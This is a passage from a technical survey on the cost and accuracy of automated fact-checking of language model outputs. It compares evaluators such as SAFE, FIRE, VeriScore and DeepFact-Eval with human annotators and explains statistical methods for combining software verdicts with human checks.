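These prices are from 2024 and 2025, and the split between token and search costs will shift as they change. In the first calculation, tokens make up 80% of the cost. With a model at a tenth of the price, the 30 verdicts and searches would cost 4 cents, and searches would make up 72% of that. Xie and colleagues measured the same shift in SAFE, where searches were 32% of the cost with GPT-4o and 87% with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. As models get cheaper, an evaluator saves a larger share of the cost by searching less.

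### What each design saves on

VeriScore reduces the work by checking fewer claims, which makes little difference for a biography but eliminates nearly all the checking for a short story. Song and colleagues also trained open models to extract and judge claims, so users can download and run those instead of paying for GPT-4.

BAFE, the program by Zhao and colleagues, reduces the number of searches by first comparing each fact with a Wikipedia page and accepting the fact if the page supports it. For each remaining fact, a model rewrites the fact to stand alone, writes one search query and judges the top five results. Zhao and colleagues found that extra queries often returned duplicates, as with *City of God*.

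On the same biographies, SAFE cost $0.493 and took 28.7 minutes per response, while BAFE cost $0.067 and took 7.2 minutes. BAFE was also closer to the human verdicts. The biographies averaged 44 facts, so SAFE took 39 seconds per fact, compared with 21 seconds for a freelancer in the biography study. However, Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE one step at a time, and software can check many facts at once.

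At each step of FIRE, a program by Xie and colleagues, the model gives a verdict if it is confident enough or otherwise writes another search query, up to a fixed limit. The program also stops searching if two queries or results in a row are nearly the same, which cut search costs in one test by about a third.

Xie and colleagues report that FIRE reduces model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Both figures are for GPT-4o-mini and compare FIRE with the average of the competing methods, one of which was very expensive. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE's total cost was lower by a factor of 10 with GPT-4o-mini but only 2.3 with GPT-4o.

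The saving also carries a risk, because FIRE with GPT-4o-mini must have based most of its verdicts on the model's memory, which failed in the case of the architect Samuel Oboh. At the price Xie and colleagues paid per search, their bill implies about one search for every three claims. GPT-4o searched about three times as often, although it is the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini's confidence also depended on how it was prompted. Its search costs tripled when Xie and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning.

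Relying on memory did little harm on these test sets. Forcing the model to search at least once per claim nearly doubled the search cost without improving the verdicts. But Xie and colleagues conclude that the field needs test sets with rarer and more complex claims, and an evaluator that seldom searches could do much worse on those.

To reduce the number of model calls, VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence instead of each claim, then gives the response and all the snippets to one small model, which extracts and judges every claim in a single call. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's output because GPT-4o couldn't do the combined task well when given only a few examples.

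At $0.75 per 1,000 searches, VeriFastScore reduced the search cost of an average response from 1.7 cents to 1.05 cents. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore, give a factor of 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual responses. Searching takes 59% of VeriFastScore's time, compared with about 20% of VeriScore's, so a faster model wouldn't help much. In a manual review of 21 responses, VeriFastScore's single call missed at least one claim in 29% of them.

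Two of these papers measured the complete cost of several systems:

| System | Measured by | Cost per claim | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Zhao and colleagues | 1.1 cents | 39 seconds |
| BAFE | Zhao and colleagues | 0.15 cents | 10 seconds |
| SAFE with GPT-4o | Xie and colleagues | 1.7 cents | 30 seconds |
| SAFE with GPT-4o-mini | Xie and colleagues | 0.60 cents | 27 seconds |
| FIRE with GPT-4o | Xie and colleagues | 0.71 cents | 8 seconds |
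| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | Xie and colleagues | 0.06 cents | 8 seconds |

The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because Xie and colleagues started from claims that had already been extracted. Even so, every system in the table is at least seven times cheaper than the biography annotators and over 400 times cheaper than the three annotators per claim in the Japanese study. The comparison with the biography annotators is probably fairer, because many of the claims in these tests were easy.

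### A whole benchmark for $50

Dentan and colleagues spent even less because they didn't need to search. They built MUCH, a collection of model answers in English, French, Spanish and German, to test methods that estimate how likely each part of an answer is to be wrong. Each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Software picked the three most relevant passages from the page, and two models each judged every claim against them.

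The $50 covered two verdicts on each of about 34,100 claims, or 0.07 cents per verdict. The price was this low because the evidence was already available, each request covered all the claims in an answer, and simple rules, rather than a model, split the answers into claims at punctuation and common words. Most claims were also only a few words long, since an average answer contained about five.

Dentan and colleagues found that a person could label about 350 claims an hour, so the whole collection would have taken about 100 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $2,000 for one verdict per claim. The models cost about a fortieth of that and gave two verdicts per claim.

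Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, which removed 24% of the answers and 39% of the claims. The price per remaining claim is still very low, at 0.24 cents. This filter makes sense for building a test set, where it's acceptable to drop difficult answers. It isn't suitable for measuring a particular model's accuracy, because the answers that are hard to judge may be the ones with the most errors.

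### Do stronger models narrow the price gap?

They can even reverse it. Xie and colleagues ran FIRE with nine models on the same 631 claims. For five of those models, the table gives the total cost per claim and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model identified false claims.

| Model | Cost per claim | Score on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 cents | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 cents | 0.57 |
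| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 cents | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.9 cents | 0.67 |
| o1-preview | 23 cents | 0.69 |

The most expensive model, o1-preview, cost 230 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and performed only slightly better. It cost 23 cents per claim, about twice as much as the freelancers in the biography study.

Llama 3.1 8B is free to download, but it cost ten times as much to use as GPT-4o-mini because Xie and colleagues had to rent a processor for about five hours to run it, and it made around five times as many searches. It also had the lowest score in the table.

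These models and prices all date from 2024. During that year, the price of an adequate verdict fell quickly. Early in the year, the instructions for two of SAFE's steps cost 1.7 cents per claim with GPT-4. By the end of the year, Xie and colleagues could run SAFE on ready-made claims for 0.6 cents each, including searches, because a much cheaper model had become good enough. Meanwhile, the price of using the strongest available model rose because models like o1-preview write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

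An evaluator can therefore spend some of the saving over human checkers on a stronger model. For claims as easy as those in these tests, there was little reason to pay for the strongest one. It is easier to justify when the evidence takes interpretation, as with the research reports that the PhD students checked. Human checking also costs the most for those claims, so even 23 cents would be a small fraction of the price of an expert.

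### What the prices leave out

The published prices cover one run of a finished system and exclude the many versions its developers have to try first. The nine-model comparison in *FIRE* cost about $256, more than half of it for o1-preview. The final system checked 559 claims for 34 cents. Anyone who adopts FIRE can use the results of that comparison without paying for it, but would have to repeat some of it for a new subject or language.

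VeriFastScore cost more to develop. Rajendhran and colleagues ran VeriScore on about 9,000 new responses to produce training and test data. At 20 claims per response, the searches alone would have cost about $134, and the work would have taken around 250 hours one response at a time. Training then took one to two days on four high-end processors. They also spent roughly $300 testing GPT-4o on the same task. They tried a version that would output only a score, but abandoned it because it was right only 45% of the time on the test set.

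The $50 cost of MUCH probably doesn't include the first round of labelling. Dentan and colleagues first allowed a neutral label, found that it caused most of the disagreements, and labelled everything again without it. The 13,000 requests they report are about what two models would need to label 6,448 answers once.

It doesn't include validation either. Two people each labelled 511 claims before the filtering and 865 after it, to compare their verdicts with each other's and with the models'. At 350 claims an hour, that is nearly eight hours of work in total, which would cost about $157 at $20 an hour, three times as much as all the automated labels. Validation would be a smaller share of the total cost in a larger project, since the sample that people check doesn't have to grow with the collection.

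Prices also don't reflect the full cost of running a model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compares people and language models on a different annotation task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Hartmann declined to publish a price for the models because he considered it misleading. He argues that AI companies were selling their services at a considerable loss, so a university would pay more to do the same work on its own machines. He also questions an earlier estimate that models use far less energy than people doing the same work. That estimate was based on a mid-sized model writing 500 words, and it included a share of the person's entire environmental footprint in the human total.

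These objections are reasonable, but Hartmann gives no figure for the size of the loss. Prices would have to rise about sevenfold for SAFE with GPT-4o to cost as much as the biography annotators, and nearly 200-fold for FIRE with GPT-4o-mini. Human annotation has hidden costs too. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of his 41 crowd workers, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93.

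The dependence on commercial search is harder to avoid. Most of these programs get Google's results through another company, so both companies' prices and terms affect them. Programs that make fewer searches are cheaper and less affected by price increases. If the price of a search rose tenfold to one cent, the searches for a 30-claim response would cost $1.50 with SAFE, 30 cents with VeriScore and 10 cents with FIRE.

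Evaluators can avoid search fees by keeping their own copy of Wikipedia. Huang and Chen (2024) did this in *FACTALIGN* because of their budget. They trained models to be more accurate over three rounds and had to check new responses in each one. Human annotation costs $4 per biography. At that rate, checking even one response for each of the roughly 1,140 new prompts in a round would have cost about $4,560. A full evaluation of a trained model with their software cost about $25.

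Huang and Chen's version counted the supported and unsupported facts in each response, and its counts correlated closely with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But their copy of Wikipedia was from December 2021, more than two years old at the time, so it lacked newer facts, as the last copy of Freebase did.

Live search avoids that problem but makes a check hard to repeat, because the results change over time. Liu and colleagues therefore saved the complete web pages their searches returned and published them with their test set. Other teams can then judge new responses against the same evidence without paying for the searches again, as long as the saved pages cover the claims in those responses.

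## How accurate are automated verdicts, and what do they still need from people?

The best automated evaluators match human verdicts on almost nine in ten claims in biographies. Several well-known evaluators do no better on research reports than a rule that marks every sentence as supported. An evaluator can misjudge many individual claims and still produce an accurate average, because its mistakes cancel out. People therefore still have to label some claims to find out which evaluator suits a given model. They also have to decide which sources to trust and settle cases where the evaluator's verdicts differ from the labels.

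### When errors cancel

Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 80 of them are true, so its factual precision is 80%. Evaluator A accepts all the true claims and half of the false ones. It gives 90 correct verdicts, but it estimates the model's precision at 90%. Evaluator B accepts 15 of the 20 false claims and rejects 15 of the true ones. Only 70 of its verdicts are correct, but its estimate is 80% because the two kinds of error cancel out.

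Both measures count the same mistakes, but one adds them and the other subtracts them:

share of wrong verdicts = (false claims accepted + true claims rejected) / all claims

error in the average = (false claims accepted − true claims rejected) / all claims

How far an evaluator's errors cancel out also depends on the model being checked. Suppose the next model makes 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and both evaluators make mistakes at the same rates as before. Evaluator B now rejects about 18 true claims and accepts about 4 false ones, so it estimates that 81% of the claims are true, which is 14 points too low. Evaluator A's estimate is only 2.5 points too high. B's estimate was closer than A's for the first model but is further off for the second, although A gives more correct verdicts on both.

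Accurate averages are enough for comparing models, but correcting a response or warning a reader about a particular sentence requires accurate verdicts on individual claims.

### FActScore's estimator

In 2023, Min and colleagues built software to replace their human annotators. For each atomic fact, the software retrieves five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the fact is about, then asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. One variant uses ChatGPT as the judge, and another uses a version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The LLaMA variant adds a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well the word can be predicted from Wikipedia's text. It accepts a fact only if the fact passes both tests.

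| Biographies by | Score from people | LLaMA variant | ChatGPT variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 61.6% | 72.3% |

Min and colleagues report an error of less than two points, but that figure requires using the better variant for each system. The LLaMA variant is off by 0.4 points when scoring ChatGPT and 9.9 when scoring PerplexityAI, while the ChatGPT variant is off by 6.8 and 0.8. The pattern resembles that of the two invented evaluators. The ChatGPT variant's most common mistake was accepting unsupported facts, which adds less error to the score when a system produces few of them.

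The ChatGPT variant was nevertheless better at judging single facts. One measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of facts marked unsupported that really were with the share of all unsupported facts that the software found. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT variant had an F1 of 0.80 and the LLaMA variant 0.71, although the LLaMA variant's average was far closer to the human score.

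LLaMA without the second test is an even clearer case. Its average for PerplexityAI was off by only 0.1 points, but its F1 was 0.51, so it must have missed many unsupported facts and rejected a similar number of supported ones. Judging each fact by a coin flip would score every system at 50%, which is 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, not much worse than the ChatGPT variant's errors of 5.1 and 6.8.

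Without human labels, a user would have had two estimates for PerplexityAI, 62% and 72%, and no way to tell which was right. Min and colleagues recommend running both variants on a new model and reporting how closely their scores correlate. The correlation was 0.99 across the 13 sets of biographies in their larger test. That is good evidence that the choice of variant hardly affects a ranking, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. The LLaMA variant ranked the three original systems correctly, yet it put ChatGPT only 3 points behind PerplexityAI, when the gap based on human labels was 13 points.

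Most of the mistakes came from the retrieved evidence. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT judge, 70% happened because the retrieved passages didn't directly support or contradict the fact, and 17% because other passages distracted the judge. In one case (3%), the judge had the right passage but still gave the wrong verdict. A small trial on summaries of ten research papers gave an average error of 7.4 points, so the estimator may also need new labels when the subject changes.

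### Biographies checked against the web

Searching the web can fill some of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues compared three evaluators with the majority verdict of their three students on 786 biographical facts. BAFE matched that verdict on 89.3% of the facts, SAFE on 84.5% and FActScore's estimator on 70.0%.

The estimator was at a disadvantage because it used one Wikipedia page per person, while the students could use the whole web. Still, about three quarters of the students' labels appear to have been "supported", so a rule that accepted every fact would have beaten the estimator.

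BAFE leads SAFE by 38 facts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to Wikipedia pages, which give more context than snippets, and partly to SAFE's extra searches, which can distract the judge. A typical student matched the majority on about 96% of the facts. That figure is slightly inflated because each student's own vote counted towards the majority, but BAFE still hasn't quite reached the level of one careful person, even on biographies.

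### Finding the evidence and using it

Niwa and colleagues separated the steps of a check more cleanly. They tested four open models of modest size and two commercial ones, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, on 1,738 of their Japanese claims. The score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels (supported, refuted and undecided) with equal weight. A model could raise its plain accuracy by favouring the most common label. If it marked every claim as supported, it would be right 53% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.23.

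Each model judged the claim from memory, then with the passage that had settled it for the annotators, and then with extracts from up to ten candidate pages:

| Model | Claim alone | Deciding passage | Candidate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.581 |
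| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

When models are given the deciding passage, the best and worst score less than 0.08 apart. The gap grows to 0.25 when they have to choose among pages, and Llama-3.1-Swallow then does almost no better than it does from memory. Testing models only with the right passage therefore misses most of the difference between good and poor evaluators.

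The two commercial models became less accurate mainly when they were given a long extract instead of a short passage. Adding more pages made almost no further difference. But the extracts always included the passage that the annotators had used, if there was one. A live search can miss that passage, so these scores are probably higher than the same models would achieve with their own searches.

All four open models became much worse at judging claims when they were also shown the user's question and the full answer. The commercial models were much less affected. When LLM-jp-4 was given the passage that settles each claim, it marked 54% of the claims as supported without the answer and 93% with it, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The model seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the answer's own claims. An evaluator that judges claims inside the full response needs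 to be tested for this error.

All six models were also 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answer the user's question than on supplementary ones. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but was right on only 67.0% of the direct answers, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. The two kinds of claim had nearly the same mix of labels, so that doesn't explain the gap.

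### Political news

The AI judge that Wilde and colleagues built for NewsBench can search the web and also receives the prompt, the full response and its date. On about 300 test claims, it matched the experts' final labels about 74% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.69. Marking every claim as true would have matched about 80%, since only a fifth were unsupported, but would have caught none of those.

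The judge was too strict. The published averages imply that it rejected about a quarter of the claims the experts had accepted. That rate can't apply to ordinary responses, because when the researchers used the judge to score four current models, it marked only 0.85% to 4.3% of their claims as false. The test claims were presumably harder than usual, so the test is weak evidence of how often the judge wrongly rejects routine claims.

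Many of the apparent mistakes were also defensible. After the senior fact-checker reviewed disputed claims, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were either correct or pointed to a real problem with the claim. The judge may be stricter than the experts, and people have to decide which standard the score should reflect.

### Research reports

The older programs do worst on research reports, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread across several papers. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check these reports. It reads the whole report for context, writes several search queries, retrieves full documents and summarises them. It then uses follow-up questions to search each document for details the summary left out, and looks for more sources once more if the evidence is still insufficient.

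They tested it on the 621 sentences that the PhD students had labelled and audited, about 59% of which were supported. The last column below follows from the published precision and recall:

| Evaluator, with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Share of sentences marked as supported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 30% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 31% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 50% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 87% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 61% |

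VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE were no more accurate than marking every sentence as supported, which would have been right about 59% of the time. VeriScore and SAFE rejected most of the supported sentences, usually because their searches hadn't found the evidence. GPT-Researcher, a general research program adapted for checking, accepted almost all the true sentences but also most of the false ones. Depending on the tool, the average verdict would make the same reports look 30% or 87% accurate.

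The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older programs because they judge atomic facts, and the researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its facts failed. A program that wrongly rejects one true fact in ten would reject about a third of true sentences that contain four facts. Even so, DeepFact-Eval leads GPT-Researcher, which judges whole sentences, by 14 points. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, about a hundred times SAFE's price per claim in earlier tests. Checking ten related sentences together lowers the cost to 21 cents per sentence and the accuracy to 76.3%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the accuracy to 87.2%, so some of the remaining errors should disappear as models improve.

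### Who is wrong when they disagree?

All these figures measure agreement with human labels, and the PhD students' first attempt showed how unreliable such labels can be. If there are two possible verdicts and the mistakes of the software and the annotators are independent, then:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose software and human annotators each label claims true or false, and their mistakes are independent. If the software is right on 95% of claims and the annotators on 90%, they agree on 86%, so the software looks less accurate than it is. Software that copied all the annotators' mistakes would agree with them on 100% of claims but be right on only 90%. An agreement rate therefore can't show that software is more accurate than its annotators, and a disagreement doesn't show which of them made the mistake.

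DeepFact-Eval's results on ExpertQA show how large the effect can be. It disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels that Huang and colleagues tested, for a score of 55%. They set aside 14 of the 90 as uncheckable. If the rest would all have been resolved as the 30 examined by blind reviewers were, its score would be about 97%. Its true accuracy is probably between those two figures.

The best way to handle this problem is to record the evidence behind each verdict. When the software and an annotator disagree, a third person can then compare their passages, ideally without knowing which came from the software, and decide which one settles the claim. That takes much less work than checking the claim from scratch. JSFactCheckBench stores a page and passage for its labels, and the latest version of the DeepFact labels includes written reasons. As the SciFact audit showed, comparing passages doesn't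 always produce an answer, and it misses any mistake that the software and the annotators share.

The DeepFact test is more circular than the others. DeepFact-Eval raised the disputes in the last two rounds of auditing, so the final labels may be biased towards the kind of evidence it finds. The 143 hidden claims are a partial safeguard because the researchers fixed their answers in advance. They report that no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval on those claims. They acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the labels to a program's tendencies. They plan to let software do most of the future auditing and bring experts back once it has changed more than 5% of the verdicts. That seems risky unless the experts also check a random sample of undisputed claims.

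### When the search results are wrong

A recorded passage is useful only if the page it comes from is reliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) points out that evaluators that use live search typically treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable. A response can therefore match its evidence perfectly and still repeat disinformation.

Text written by language models can also make search evidence circular. A model invents a detail, a website publishes it, and a search returns the page as evidence when another model makes the same claim. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that AI-written text is already common online and that AI systems retrieve it. Its simulations cover models that retrieve their own articles. It leaves the case of one model retrieving another's articles to future work, though that case is closer to an evaluator's situation.

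Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe how search results degrade in two stages. First, polished machine-written pages crowd out other sources, and then poor or deliberately misleading pages get in. In their experiments with misleading pages, a standard keyword-based ranking method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models blocked more of it. The 19% measures how much harmful content reaches the judge, not how many verdicts change. The first stage may be harder to notice, because ten pages that repeat one machine-written text look like ten sources that agree.

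A good page also helps only if the evaluator reads it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search improved models' accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, so searching the web is still much better than relying on memory. But with identical search results, one setup answered without opening any page 76% of the time, and another only 2.6% of the time. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated in 6.4% of cases, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so reading may not account for the whole difference. The result is still a concern for SAFE and VeriScore, which are designed to judge from snippets.

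One defence is to rate sources. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compared credibility ratings from experts with ratings estimated by software. The experts' ratings were more reliable, but the software could cover many more sites. JSFactCheckBench's list of approved domains is a simpler version of the same idea. The list keeps out anonymous pages, but it leaves some claims undecided and doesn't separate good pages from bad ones on the same site. With either method, people have to decide which sources are acceptable, but they can do it once per site instead of once per claim.

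### Judges from the same family

Language models may also be lenient towards text that they, or closely related models, have written. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were presumably responding to something in the text itself.

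However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, looked for the same effect and found no strong pattern. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, because models from the judge's own family may have written the better answers. These studies also deal largely with ratings and rankings, which depend partly on taste. Taste matters less when the judge is checking whether a passage gives 1867 as a birth year. The risk is greater when the evidence is thin and the judge relies on memory, since related models may have learned the same mistakes.

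Two variants of FActScore's estimator scored ChatGPT's biographies too high, and general leniency explains both results better than favouritism does. The ChatGPT variant overestimated the scores by 6.8 points, while LLaMA, with the same kind of passages and without the second test, overestimated them by 17.1 points.

NewsBench is harder to interpret. Its factuality judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models it scored. The judge marked 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims as false, compared with 3.1% to 4.3% for the models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.5 may well have been the most accurate of the four, but the published agreement with experts combines responses from all the model families, so it can't show whether the judge was equally strict with each. Comparing the judge's verdicts with expert labels separately for each family would settle the question.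 A second judge from another company would be cheaper, but it might also be biased towards certain models.

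## How few human checks are enough when software does the rest?

About 400 human checks can measure a model's factual precision to within roughly four percentage points, and a good automated evaluator can cut the number of checks needed by about half. This reduction usually shrinks as the tested model improves. The sample measures only an average, so it can't show that a particular response is free of errors.

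### Correcting the software's average

The basic method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who adapted it from survey sampling. Software scores a large number of claims, N, and people check a random sample of n claims that the software also scores. The average difference between the two sets of verdicts in the sample estimates how far off the software is, so adding it to the software's average corrects that average:

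estimate = average of f over N claims + average of (y − f) over n claims

Suppose the software marks 84% of 10,000 claims as supported. In a random sample of 250 claims from the full set, it marks 210 as supported and people mark 200. The human count is lower by 10 out of 250, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 80%.

The variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately:

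variance ≈ Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term almost disappears when N is large, and N can be large because software can score thousands of claims cheaply. The second term depends on how often people and software disagree.

### How many checks the software saves

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true and an evaluator wants a standard error of 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. A single human verdict has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so without software the evaluator needs 0.16 / 0.02² = 400 human checks. These cost $3,000 at the Japanese study's rate of $7.50 per claim.

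If software agrees with people on 90% of claims and wrongly accepts as many as it wrongly rejects, the difference y − f is −1 for 5% of claims, +1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is therefore 0.10. The evaluator then needs 0.10 / 0.02² = 250 checks when N is very large, or 261 with 10,000 scored claims.

A later version of the method multiplies the software's verdicts by a weight, so that less reliable software has less influence. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with the best weight and a very large N, the number of checks depends only on the correlation ρ between human and software verdicts:

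checks with software = checks without it × (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ is 0.69, which reduces the human checks needed from 400 to 211. The table also includes software with 98% agreement and the two invented evaluators from the discussion of cancelling errors. Evaluator A accepted every true claim and half the false ones, while B made many mistakes that cancelled out.

| Software | Error in its own average | Checks, plain correction | Checks, best weight | Cost, best weight |
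|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 | 400 | $3,000 |
| 90% agreement, errors split evenly | 0 | 250 | 211 | $1,583 |
| 98% agreement, errors split evenly | 0 | 50 | 49 | $368 |
| Evaluator A, 90% agreement | 10 points too high | 225 | 223 | $1,673 |
| Evaluator B, 70% agreement | 0 | 750 | 399 | $2,993 |

Evaluator B's average is exactly right, but using it saves only one human check. Nobody knows in advance that its errors cancel out, and confirming this takes as many checks as measuring the model directly. Evaluator A's average is off by 10 points, but using it saves 177 checks because it makes fewer errors and the correction removes its bias.

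### What the calculation assumes

The annotators must check a random sample of claims. If they choose claims that look interesting or quick to settle, the average difference between their labels and the software's describes only those claims. The software also has to stay fixed. If a developer adjusts its instructions until it matches the human labels and then uses the same labels for the correction, the software will look more accurate than it is.

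The human labels also have to be correct. Suppose annotators accept every true claim but catch only 53% of the false ones, the low estimate for the PhD students' first attempt. The corrected estimate for the model above would then be about 89% instead of 80%. More checks of this quality would narrow the interval around 89% without bringing the estimate closer to 80%.

Finally, the formulas treat claims as independent, but claims from one response aren't, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. The usual correction in survey statistics multiplies the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims checked per response and r is the correlation between verdicts within a response. If r is 0.1 and people check all 35 facts in each biography, the 400 checks needed without software become 1,760.

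Taking one claim from each response avoids this, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) did in a human audit of VeriScore's verdicts. However, the biography study's price of 12 cents per fact depended on checking many facts against one article. At that price, 1,760 checks cost $211, so 400 checks on separate responses are cheaper only if each costs less than 53 cents.

### How often should people check?

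The best proportion depends on the prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of claims that people should check to get the most accurate estimate for a given budget:

share checked = √[(software price / human price) × D / (Var(y) − D)]

D is the average squared difference between human and software verdicts, which equals the disagreement rate when there are two labels. If D is near or above Var(y), the software isn't worth using with the plain correction, and people should check everything.

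If software costs 1 cent per claim, human checks cost $7.50 each, and agreement is 90% as in the example, people should check about one claim in 21. To reach a standard error of 2 points, the software scores about 5,450 claims and people check 257 of them. This costs about $1,980 in total, compared with $3,000 for human checks alone.

At 12 cents per human check, people should check 37% of the claims. This costs about $45 in total, compared with $48 for people alone. That saving wouldn't pay for setting up the software. Combining human and software checks makes most sense where human checks are expensive, which is also where the software tends to be least accurate.

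### Why better models are harder to measure with software

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the evaluator agrees with people on at least half of the claims but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's accuracy. In that case, no unbiased method that uses a random sample can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many claims the software scores.

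When an evaluator is no more accurate than the model it checks, its mistakes are at least as common as the errors it is supposed to find. If 95% of a model's claims are true and the evaluator is right 95% of the time, measuring how often the evaluator is wrong is about as hard as measuring how often the model is wrong. High agreement with human annotators doesn't help by itself, because an evaluator that accepted every claim would also be right 95% of the time.

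Suppose the software with 90% agreement is used on a model whose claims are 95% true, and its error rates on true claims and on false claims stay the same. Agreement rises to about 93%, but the reduction in human checks falls from 47% to 26%. A standard error of one percentage point would require 475 human checks without the software and 354 with it.

When the evaluator is more accurate than the model, the possible reduction in human labels is larger. If the evaluator makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce it by a factor of up to four, though in the worked example the reduction was only a factor of 1.9.

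Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers in place of the answer key. This never cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, the reduction came close to half in some cases but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number slightly further.

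The limit doesn't always apply to factuality. Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks where judging is much easier than answering, and an evaluator that can search the web has an advantage over a model writing from memory. Whether that advantage is large enough depends on the evaluator and the subject. The published accuracy figures for several evaluators imply these savings with the best weight:

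| Evaluator | Claims | Agreement with people | Implied saving in human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | Research reports | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-Researcher | Research reports | 69% | 14% |
| SAFE | Research reports | 56% | 4% |
| NewsBench judge | Political news | 74% | About 14% |

These estimates are rough because neither test set was a random sample of ordinary claims. But even with DeepFact-Eval, people would have to do more than half of the checks.

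### Savings measured on biographies

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct test on factuality. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, and the researchers set out to estimate how often a biography was consistent with known facts about the person. They started with 250 labelled pairs of a biography and a fact, then added verdicts from a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, used alone or with up to three copies debating over one or two rounds.

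Their method divides the budget among versions of the cheap judge. Its error was lower than that of the 250 labels alone at every budget they tried, and it also beat prediction-powered inference with any single version. At the largest budgets, the 95% intervals contained the right answer about 94% of the time.

However, the "gold" labels came from five votes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from people. Cowen-Breen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of voting agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cheap verdicts on factuality can reduce the number of expensive ones needed. It is weaker evidence about human labour, because two models from the same family may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

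### Sending people the doubtful claims

Random sampling seems wasteful when many of the claims are as easy to check as Marie Curie's birth year. An evaluator could instead send people the most important claims, those the software labels with low confidence, or those on which two programs give different verdicts. People then find more errors per check, but the claims they check no longer represent the rest.

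If the software with 90% agreement checks 10,000 claims, it might reject 2,000 and accept 8,000, with 500 errors in each group. If people check only a sample of the rejected claims, they overturn a quarter of those verdicts, an average difference of +25 points. Adding that to the software's 80% acceptance rate gives an impossible 105%. If people check all 2,000 rejected claims and correct only those, the estimate is 85%, which is plausible but 5 points too high because the 500 wrongly accepted claims remain uncorrected.

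The remedy is to divide each difference by π, the probability that the claim had of being checked:

estimate = average over all N claims of [f + (y − f) × c / π]

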